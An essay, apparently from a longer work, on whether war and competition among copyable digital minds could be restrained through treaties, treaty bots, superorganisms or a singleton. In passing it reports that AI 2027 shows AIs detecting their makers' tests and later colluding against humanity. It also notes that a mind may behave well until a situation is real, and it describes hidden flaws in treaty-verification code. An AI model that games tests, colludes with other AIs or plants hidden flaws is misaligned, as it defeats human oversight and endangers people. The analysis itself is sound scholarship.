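War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. In his example, two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

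Private information can make that settlement impossible to find. If both states feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both of them $80. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and sometimes to hide it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not explain its plans without spoiling them, and Russia would have had no reason to believe a general claim that the Japanese army was good.

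A commitment problem can cause war even if each side knows everything about the other. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. The winner of a war this year takes both sums, and war again costs each side $20. B has an 80 per cent chance of winning this year, but A is growing so fast that B's chance next year will be only 10 per cent. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140 to B and 0.2 × 200 − 20 = $20 to A. Both would do better with a deal that gave B $150 over the two years and A $50. But B can receive at most $100 this year. The other $50 would have to come next year, when A could refuse to pay because B would be too weak to fight for it. B therefore attacks now, since the $140 it expects from war is more than the $100 it can be sure of getting from a deal.

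A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. If the attacker in the original example has a 75 per cent chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either side, and they can't both get $55 from a peaceful split. Repeated dealings helped keep the fishers of Alanya honest, but they don't help when the victim of a betrayal may not survive to retaliate.

Minds that could copy themselves would make both problems worse. A power whose workforce doubled every week would overtake its rivals far faster than any rising state in history. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that satellites can show how many data centres a country has but not which algorithms they run. It also estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone had superintelligence. Nobody could then make that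 country keep its earlier promises.

One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give away part of what is making it stronger. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Two powers with digital workforces could likewise share hardware so that neither pulled far ahead.

### Lie detectors, proofs and deposits

In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders expected only "some blustering" from Russia and took the risk. A reliable lie detector might have convinced them that the warning was serious. Assadi notes that current lie detection methods are not reliable, but thinks better ones could let leaders show how determined they are. A lie detector would help less in the example of the two payments, because A could honestly intend to pay B next year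 and then no longer have any reason to when the time came.

Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that such methods might one day let the United States show that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without telling an attacker how to destroy them. This would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that has caused many arms talks to fail. But a proof covers only the information that goes into it. A country could prove that its registered computers run exactly a million minds while running another million on unregistered ones.

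Deposits address the commitment problem directly. Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty hand over large sums in advance and lose them if they break it. In the example, A could place $50 with a neutral party this year, and B would no longer need to attack. But the deposit has to stay out of A's reach next year, when A will be much stronger. It also has to be worth more than A could gain by cheating, which is impossible if cheating could win A most of the world's wealth. Software can already hold deposits without a bank, but according to Assadi its main users so far have been criminals, such as gangs demanding ransoms for stolen data.

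Some writers expect advanced AI systems to show each other their code, so that each can verify what the other will do. Assadi doubts it will be that easy. If these systems are much larger versions of today's neural networks, their code may be no more readable to them than human brains are to humans. They might redesign themselves to be easier to read, since a mind that others can trust gets better deals. But technology might also favour deception, and Assadi thinks nobody should be confident either way.

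Copying offers a way to test a mind without reading it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests putting copies of an upload through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations to learn its loyalties. Every later copy of the same saved mind would start with those loyalties. But a clever mind may suspect a test and behave well until the situation is real. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, an AI works out that its makers may be setting traps for it, even though they removed explicit mentions of the idea from its training data.

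### Machines that enforce treaties

Parties that can't trust each other might trust a machine to carry out their agreement. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that would do this even if the parties later changed their minds. Such systems could apply terms that need judgment and are too vague for an ordinary contract, but most would have to be at least as intelligent as a human.

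Each party would need to know that the other had not hidden a flaw in the machine. They could build it together, but this fails if one of them is not skilled enough to spot a flaw the other has hidden. Or the less skilled party could design the machine and the more skilled party could inspect it, which is safer if the less skilled party can design one that is good enough.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how well programmers can hide such a flaw. The contest asks people to write a program that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. That year's challenge, developed with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, involved an imaginary disarmament treaty. Inspectors would measure an object that a country claimed was a warhead, and the program would compare the result with a trusted measurement. To protect secrets, it would report only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write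 code that passed its tests but then returned "yes" for fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, which allowed an object with very little nuclear material to pass.

Assadi takes this account from a 2020 study and adds his colleague Lennart Heim's caution that the trick might have failed in a programming language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does. Even with such a proof, the parties could still misunderstand what the program was meant to do. The judges also knew that every entry contained a trick and were choosing the best one, so the contest doesn't show how often real inspectors would be fooled. But the program only had to compare two sets of measurements, and a treaty bot would be vastly more complicated.

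AI 2027 describes the idea on the largest scale. In one of its endings, the United States and China have built huge robot armies by 2029. Their AI systems propose that both countries replace them with a single successor, Consensus-1, which they design together to want both nations to flourish. An accompanying note explains why cheating halfway through the replacement would be risky. If a country broke the deal when 30 per cent of its infrastructure already ran the new system, it would have to fight that 30 per cent as well as its rival. Hiding a data centre would also be risky, because the country's own machines would be looking for it.

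In the story, both AI systems have goals their makers never intended. They reach a real compromise, but only with each other, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. The scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but it illustrates the danger that machines negotiating for people could solve the problem of cooperation for themselves and leave people out.

Bostrom and Shulman think AI would help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. Even with a machine to carry out their promises, two parties may fail to agree on how to divide the gains, because one of them may threaten to walk away in the hope of a larger share.

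### Copies that would die for each other

Shulman argues that copying could produce a new kind of party to any agreement, which he calls a "superorganism". This is a group of related uploads whose members are willing to die for the group's goals.

Such a group would have a large economic advantage. It could save one of its members at her most rested and alert, copy her for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times for jobs of less than an hour. The group could also try different ways of teaching a skill on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest. Ordinary uploads would object to being deleted. In a market where wages had fallen to subsistence, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid them for hardware.

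Some people might already accept these terms. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Others might see deletion as a soldier sees death in battle, and accept it millions of times as long as another copy carried on their work. A few such people would be enough for selection to start with.

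Restraint would be easy within a group of minds that shared the same goals. Suppose the group discovers a better way to train engineers. If the trained copies multiplied freely, they would drive engineers' wages down to subsistence and the group would gain little. Its members could limit the number of copies without a law or a contract, and the group could delete each copy before its values had time to drift. Outsiders could still undercut the group, as they could with Hanson's cartels of copies.

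Relations between groups could be more dangerous. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who value their own lives would dread those odds, but for a superorganism the losses would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, because it could replace its members as it used the spoils to build new hardware.

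In Fearon's terms, the cost of war has fallen. Suppose two evenly matched sides are competing for $100. If war would cost each side $20, any split that gives each between $30 and $70 keeps the peace, and they go to war only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent. If war would cost each side only $2, the range shrinks to $48 to $52, and estimates that add up to 105 per cent are enough to cause a war. The prize may also grow. Bostrom and Shulman note that bombing a country destroys its economy, but an attacker who hacked a digital population could replace the minds and keep the machines running.

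Deterrence would still be possible, but it would have to threaten something the group valued more than its members, such as its hardware or its plans. Bostrom and Shulman make the same point about the law, which relies on individuals fearing punishment. They suggest that penalties might have to target a group's goals or the people who created it.

Shulman also suggests how such groups could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a program whose code everyone could read. Any inspector could raise the alarm. The inspectors' messages would be public and too short to carry hidden information. After each inspection, the team would return to an earlier saved state and forget what it had seen, as Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector would. There could be enough copies for every resident to have an inspector.

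This comes closer than any historical treaty to letting inspectors see everything while revealing almost nothing. But it all depends on the program that houses the inspectors, and a dishonest party would try to hide a flaw there. Shulman recognises that the same methods could support either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Stronger cooperation within groups can also weaken cooperation between them, as when companies form a cartel and use their combined influence to resist regulation.

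### When minds merge

In a September 2026 essay, Beren Millidge asks whether separate minds would last at all. Each human mind has to do everything for itself because it sits in a skull with a slow connection to the outside. AI systems could share memories and skills directly, and perhaps join into what he calls a supermind.

He starts with a simple model of selection. If a kind of mind has fitness S, its share of the population is proportional to

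e^(βS)

where β measures how strong selection is. Take two designs with fitness of 1 and 0.9. When β is 10, the better design is about 2.7 times as common as the other. When β is 100, it is about 22,000 times as common. Under strong enough selection, only the best design is left.

Nature is more varied than this because a creature's fitness depends on what other creatures are doing, as Millidge argued in his earlier talk. Here he adds that stronger selection can then preserve variety, because it acts more strongly against any departure from a stable mix. But this protection disappears if one trait helps in every situation, and general intelligence might be such a trait. Humans, for example, can't outrun a tiger, but they can build cars and guns. Millidge once predicted that specialised AI would become more important, but he now says he was wrong, because general systems have become more dominant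 in recent years.

A supermind might still contain enormous variety, much as a human body contains neurons, liver cells and blood cells. The body limits how its cells multiply, and cancer develops when cells escape those limits. A supermind would likewise limit copying among its parts, and the parts would have no choice about it.

Separate minds could survive if independence brought benefits that a supermind couldn't reproduce, if merging had serious drawbacks, or if an early coalition were strong enough to stop any one mind from taking over. Distance would give little protection within the solar system, because signals reach the outer planets in hours, and empires in the age of sail held together despite delays of months. Millidge calls all of this wildly speculative. If he is right about merging, restraint would get easier because fewer parties would need restraining. The superminds would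 still compete with each other, unless only one remained.

### Rivals that do not want an agreement

Lie detectors and treaty bots help parties that would like to stop competing. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished situations in which the competitors would like to stop from ones in which some of them are happy with how things are going.

In an arms race, both sides would usually rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. Similarly, if every party in a race to settle space is using up resources to arrive first, they could all prefer to use less. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everyone gains from an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

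He is more worried about growth-maximizing agents, which value growth and resources for their own sake. He calls them "locusts", though he later regretted the insult. An ordinary rival wants a galaxy to do something with it, even if only to make paperclips, whereas a growth-maximizing agent might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. In the earlier table, each of the two powers preferred mutual limits on copying (worth 3) to mutual competition (worth 2). A growth-maximizing power would prefer mutual competition, so there would be no shared interest in limits for an agreement to protect.

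Whether such agents would win depends partly on an idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that AI systems with goals hostile to ours control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, and humans would keep 99 per cent overall. They would need to be able to copy whatever works and postpone enjoying the proceeds, but they wouldn't need to be ruthless by nature. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could use that strategy first.

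The assumption fails if some strategies are open only to agents with bad or unusual values. Carlsmith suggests that decent agents may refuse to lie, or to run an economy that depends on suffering. They may have frail humans to protect. They may spend resources on making sure their successors share their values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. They also can't burn every galaxy for extra speed, because they want to use the galaxies for other things. People may also be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand.

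Even a small disadvantage adds up. If the hostile 1 per cent grows 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else, it will make up half the total after about 460 years and 99 per cent after about 920.

Millidge points out that a strategy may work only for someone in a particular position. Anyone can announce a new name for a lake, but people take notice when a president does. Those who already hold power and resources may therefore keep them for a long time against a cleverer rival. Some people Carlsmith has met are confident that defence will beat attack in space, but he is not.

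A growth-maximizing agent might accept a border, because war would use up resources it wants. But on its own side of the border, it would grow faster than its neighbours. They would then have to choose between fighting while they were still strong and relying on a promise that the agent would soon have no reason to keep. Containing such an agent would therefore be much easier early on.

Never creating one would be better still. Carlsmith's suggestions include bans on making such agents and limits on reproduction, space settlement and military build-up. The bans might have to cover gradual change as well as deliberate attempts, because competition favors agents that care a little more about power for its own sake, and ordinary agents could come to value it more over many generations.

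He finds these remedies frightening and compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. A government able to enforce them could become a tyranny or stop all progress. He also thinks a world of growth-maximizing agents might be less bleak than it sounds, because the agents would have to be highly intelligent and intelligence may bring consciousness. On balance, he believes the best futures require a good deal of control over competition. This seems right if such agents are likely to appear, but nobody has much evidence about how likely that is.

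### The old conditions among new minds

In the historical cases, restraint lasted best when cheating offered little gain, but the temptation to copy minds would be strong and constant. Governments might reduce it with an arrangement like the fur seal treaty, permitting copying only in certain places and giving those who held back a share of the earnings. That would work for parties that wanted the income, but a growth-maximizing agent would want the copies as well.

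Cheating would become easier to detect in some ways and harder in others. Inspectors who could read every process on a machine and then forget it would know more than any nuclear inspector has. But like chemical weapons inspectors, they could easily miss what nobody had declared.

An agreement among a few superorganisms or superminds would have the advantage Barrett found in small groups. But the number of parties might grow, because an escaped copy could become a new power that hadn't signed the agreement.

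Enforcement could improve most. A treaty bot could respond to a violation in seconds, and exact copies of it could serve for thousands of years without ageing or losing interest. A permanent limit on copying would need enforcement like this, which no village, empire or treaty organisation has had. But a hidden flaw in the bot or an unjust rule in the treaty would also persist.

Much would also depend on the order in which these technologies arrived. Copying a mind takes only the mind and a spare computer. Machines that rivals could trust to police them all would take much longer to develop, and in the meantime competition could change the minds. Shulman expects that uploads would eventually try to form a singleton to escape this competition, but he warns that by then selection might have given them values that humans would find worthless. Even an agreement that held perfectly could then protect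 only those values.

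## How likely a singleton, a lasting agreement or neither is

Only a power strong enough to restrain all future minds could control competition among them. Bostrom calls such a power a singleton. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, and in 2005 he called this "more likely true than not".

Bostrom's hypothesis is weaker than it may seem, because it has no deadline and many arrangements would count as a singleton. A stable alliance of leading powers would qualify, as would a convergence of all advanced cultures on the same values, so many lasting agreements to limit copying would too. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

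### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom points to the long growth of political units, from bands of foragers to nation states and regional alliances. He also expects technology to help. Better surveillance and lie detection would make it easier for a central authority to find its opponents, though cryptography would help them hide.

A single power might also gain a decisive lead and use it to stop others from catching up. A lead of a given length matters more when everyone is growing faster. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the one that is six months ahead is about 1.5 per cent larger. If both double every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as large.

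Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent.

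Even a huge economic lead might not be enough for one country to rule the world. The American nuclear monopoly did not lead to world rule, and North Korea's nuclear weapons give it far more influence than its small economy would. A reliable defence against nuclear missiles could make an economic lead matter more. But growth might speed up in several countries at nearly the same time, and then none would have a decisive lead.

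Bostrom also thinks a catastrophe could create support for a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But neither body could coerce a great power, and the popular campaign for world government that followed Hiroshima had faded by about 1950. Graber (2015) more hopefully interprets joining these bodies as a new, voluntary form of political growth. He finds that this growth was closely related to population density, but he has only eleven data points, one per decade, and almost any two things that changed steadily over the twentieth century would appear related.

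### From half a million villages to 193 states

In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. He put the current number at 193. If the number kept halving about every 310 years, the average rate since then, one state would be left around 4350. Carneiro gave no date, saying only that a world state would take hundreds of years, maybe thousands.

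He thought war created larger political units when the losers had nowhere to go. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move and plant its crops elsewhere, so villages stayed independent. In the coastal valleys of Peru, desert, mountains and sea hemmed people in. The losers had to stay and submit, and villages merged into chiefdoms and later states. The Earth now resembles a Peruvian valley, because almost no unclaimed land is left. Space would be more like the Amazon until someone had claimed all of it, so a world state that let colonists leave might soon have rivals again.

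A simple count treats Monaco and China alike. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, instead used an "effective number" of states:

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one state's share of the world's land or people. If four states have shares of 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent, the effective number of states, N, is 3, the same as for three equal states. Over 5,000 years, N fell from nearly a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. Taagepera fitted exponential curves to both declines and extended them until they reached a single state.

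Taagepera returned to the question with Miroslav Nemčok in *More People, Fewer States* (2024). The chapter *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) extrapolates the trend in the largest state's share of the world instead of the effective number of states.

| Source | What the projection extends | Year of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | Effective number, by area and population together | About 4000 |
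| *More People, Fewer States* | Effective number by area | About 3700 |
| *More People, Fewer States* | Effective number by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest state's area | About 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest state's share of population | About 5300 |

The projected dates span 1,600 years although they all draw on the same history, and Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions. Some of the old patterns no longer hold. In Taagepera's model, the effective number of states by population should be about the square root of the number by area. This was true 5,000 years ago, when there were about a thousand by population and a million by area. Later, when the number by area was 24, the model implied about 5 by population, but the actual number was 15. *More People, Fewer States* also finds that the most populous state's share of the world's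 people has been falling since 1800. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

No state has ever ruled the world, and the largest empires have held only about a quarter of its land. The trend toward larger states is weak evidence that a world state will eventually form and almost no evidence that one will form this century, but it doesn't rule that out. The largest states grew in jumps, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, which Taagepera and Nemčok link to faster communication, and digital minds could bring another jump.

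### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt proposes a mechanism that would produce one. He argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and will fight for this. Without an authority above them, states can fight with armies, and better weapons keep making war more destructive.

Wendt describes five stages leading to a world state. States begin as enemies that may conquer each other, then accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. Later they settle disputes peacefully, and then they also promise to defend one another. Finally, they give a world state the sole right to use organised force. He considers the first four stages unstable. Even under mutual defence, for example, any country could withdraw and rearm.

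Wendt admits that the last step is the hardest to explain, because the great powers have the most to lose. He argues that destructive weapons will spread until small states and groups can threaten large ones, and that the great powers will then find it safer to grant everyone rights that a court can enforce. He guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

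Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that calling a world state inevitable draws attention away from the choices that could make it possible. The mechanism could also lead to other outcomes. Destructive weapons could produce a lasting standoff, as they have between the nuclear powers, or a war with no survivors to learn from it. A small state that can threaten a large one may deter it without merging with it.

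Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable fits digital minds especially badly. States give up limited wars partly because their citizens don't want to die in them, but the members of Shulman's superorganisms would readily accept death. Wendt gives good reasons to expect some pressure towards a world state, but not to conclude that one must form.

### One authority without one mind

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect advanced intelligence to be plural and social, and argue that the usual picture of a single, godlike machine is almost certainly wrong. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from larger primate groups, language and writing, all of which let many minds think together.

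They also cite their own experiments on reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among people with different views, although their developers did not train them to do this. When the researchers encouraged these debates, they found that the debates helped explain the models' better results on hard problems. They expect billions of people to work with trillions of AI agents, and want AI systems in different branches of government to check one another.

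These experiments are about how minds think, not who holds power. A model that debates with itself can still belong to one company. Bostrom's singleton could contain any number of independent agents, as a democracy does. The checks that Evans and colleagues want would form a singleton if they covered the whole world and nobody could overthrow them. Their argument makes rule by one giant mind seem less likely, but it has little bearing on whether many minds will end up under one authority.

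Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton could stay unified. Its parts would specialise and come to want different things, and with no outside enemy they would have little reason to cooperate. The essay adds that mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems seem to rule out a mind that can fully predict itself.

Tokugawa Japan is a partial counterexample, since it stayed united for two centuries while facing little threat from abroad. The theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but a government only needs to be reliable enough, and its members can check one another. Palladium's argument about factions is stronger, because many states have fallen apart in the way it describes.

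### Assadi's three routes

Assadi turns his three ways of avoiding an evolutionary future (a world government, multilateral coordination and defensive advantage) into an estimate. If competition is certain to shape the future when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier routes have failed. If the three chances of failure are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, an evolutionary future has at least a 21 per cent chance. If they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25, the minimum is 1 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that dismissing the danger takes a lot of optimism. For the minimum to be 1 per cent with equal chances, each route would need almost an 80 per cent chance of existing if the earlier ones failed.

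The same distrust could prevent both a world government and an agreement, so it would be a mistake to estimate the chance of getting neither by multiplying their separate chances of failure. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, both would fail 25 per cent of the time. But if an agreement failed in 80 per cent of the cases without a world government, both would fail 40 per cent of the time.

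The formula gives only a minimum because a route can exist and still fail to restrain competition. A world government might permit free copying, collapse after a few centuries, or arrive after competition had already changed what minds want. An alliance that controlled weapons might never agree to limit copying. If restraint failed in a quarter of the cases where at least one route existed, the 21 per cent would rise to about 41 per cent and the 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. Even someone confident that a world government will emerge therefore has reason to worry about what it will do.

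All these figures assume that humanity survives and stays in control of its AI systems until then. If there were a 10 per cent chance that it did not, the 21 per cent would fall to about 19 per cent.

Coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi thinks some political quarrels may really be about facts, which better social science could settle. People might also discover moral truths as they discovered the laws of physics, or reach similar values through careful reflection even if no such truths exist. He doesn't claim that any of these is likely.

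Prosperity might help too, because rich people have more to lose from a fight and less use for what they could win. In a simple model, well-being is the logarithm of the ratio of income to subsistence income, and losing a fight reduces someone to subsistence. Someone with twice the subsistence income would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of losing for a chance to double their income, while someone with 1,000 times the subsistence income would accept only about 9 per cent. But unrestricted copying would push incomes back towards subsistence, removing this source of caution when it was most needed.

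### Competing now and enjoying it later

Defensive advantage requires neither a government nor an agreement. A group could compete as hard as anyone while territory was unclaimed, then pursue its own values once nobody could take its share. It would not fall behind, because until then it would behave much like a growth-maximizing agent. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013.

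A group that worked without rest for a million years and then lived as it liked for a billion would give up only about a thousandth of its time. But few people today would make that trade, and Assadi is unsure whether future minds would.

The group would also have to keep its values while it waited. After a million years of being rewarded for growth, its members might no longer want anything else. They could store copies of the founders and consult them, but would still have to choose to obey them. Outsiders would have trouble telling such a group from one that only wanted to grow, because the two would behave alike until the race ended.

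The plan also needs defence to eventually beat attack, and people disagree about whether it would in space. A fleet that crossed ten light years would have to bring its own fuel and weapons, while the defenders could draw on the energy of a whole star. But a missile launched from that distance at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only 37 days after the light from its launch, and each kilogram of it would strike with the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT. The missile could wreck a settlement but not capture it, though an attacker might be willing to wait and move in later.

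In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put separate groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, so no attack could cross between them. But rivals within the same group could still fight, and competition might have determined who lived in each group long before then.

### Lasting ten thousand years

A singleton or an agreement would also have to last. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is

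0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent

Even 0.1 per cent a year would be very low by historical standards. Taagepera found that large states stayed above half their greatest size for a median of 130 years, and that this median had not changed in 5,000 years. If the risk were constant, the chance of shrinking below half would be about 0.5 per cent each year.

Rulers have often struggled to keep control of their subordinates. Carneiro describes Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now the US state of Georgia, whose ruler left conquered chiefs in office. When a Spanish expedition visited in the sixteenth century, one of these chiefs had stopped paying tribute. Powhatan, who ruled much of coastal Virginia when the English arrived, replaced conquered chiefs with his brothers and sons. A digital ruler could go further and appoint copies of itself.

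Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions far more stable than any in history. Assadi gives some of the reasons. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and written instructions don't convey everything their authors meant. AI systems need not age or die. They could keep detailed records of their founders' values, correct copying errors, and restore an earlier version of any system whose goals had drifted.

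Backups can greatly reduce some risks. If an authority kept its records at ten sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a year, and replaced any losses every January, the chance of losing all ten in one year would be one in 10^20. This assumes that the sites fail independently, but a flaw in software they shared could destroy them all at once.

The risk of a breakaway could also fall over time. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay settling space until it could create colonists who wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass this desire on. Each generation would check the next more thoroughly. If the chance of a breakaway were 1 per cent in the first generation and halved in each one after that, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent forever. If it stayed at 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 1,000 generations without a breakaway would be about 0.004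 per cent.

These methods make it plausible that a future order could far outlast any past state. But they would work only if its founders could build AI systems that reliably did what they intended, and the order might still meet a stronger civilisation from elsewhere. Old values may also become hard to apply. Palladium argues that liberty, for example, meant something much clearer to Americans in the eighteenth century than it does now. An authority that never changed its values might eventually enforce rules that no longer made sense, but revising them could gradually lead it away from its original aims.

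### The case against a singleton

The same features that would make a good singleton last would also preserve a bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically no one in the main scholarly debates favours a world government modelled on a centralised state that rules by force. Even Wendt presents his theory as an explanation of where the world is heading, without arguing that people should want that outcome.

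The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government could make tyranny permanent. In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, he argued that totalitarian regimes have been vulnerable when a dictator died and when their people could see freer, richer countries abroad. Life extension could remove the first weakness and a world government the second. He guessed that the chance of a totalitarian world government lasting at least a thousand years was 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1 per cent if it didn't fall.

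Wendt thinks a despotic world state would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. That may have been true of past empires, which needed their subjects to work and fight, but a ruler with loyal digital workers and soldiers would not need cooperation from subjects.

Robin Hanson worries more about stagnation. Large organisations tend to become rigid as they age, and competitors normally replace them, but a world government would have no competitors. It might also ban useful technologies everywhere, whereas independent countries would have tried them and learned from the results. Bostrom accepts much of this, since a singleton would have no neighbours whose inventions and reforms it could copy.

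Bostrom replies that a singleton need not resemble a large human bureaucracy. It could confine itself to a few tasks, such as preventing war, and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone. It could keep many different societies within its borders so that they could learn from one another's mistakes. It could also allow experiments and step in only if one threatened its basic laws. He adds that having no singleton is dangerous too, because one state or small group might gain a decisive lead and seize power. A singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

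These replies show that a good singleton is possible, but a real one might still be bad. The societies inside it would keep their independence only as long as the central authority allowed it, and a tyrant would probably shut down any that made his rule look bad. Limits on the authority's power would help only if the authority could not remove them.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should try to create a singleton now, even if nothing else could prevent a disaster in the long run. He also warns that trying to impose one by force on powerful opponents would have serious drawbacks and risks.
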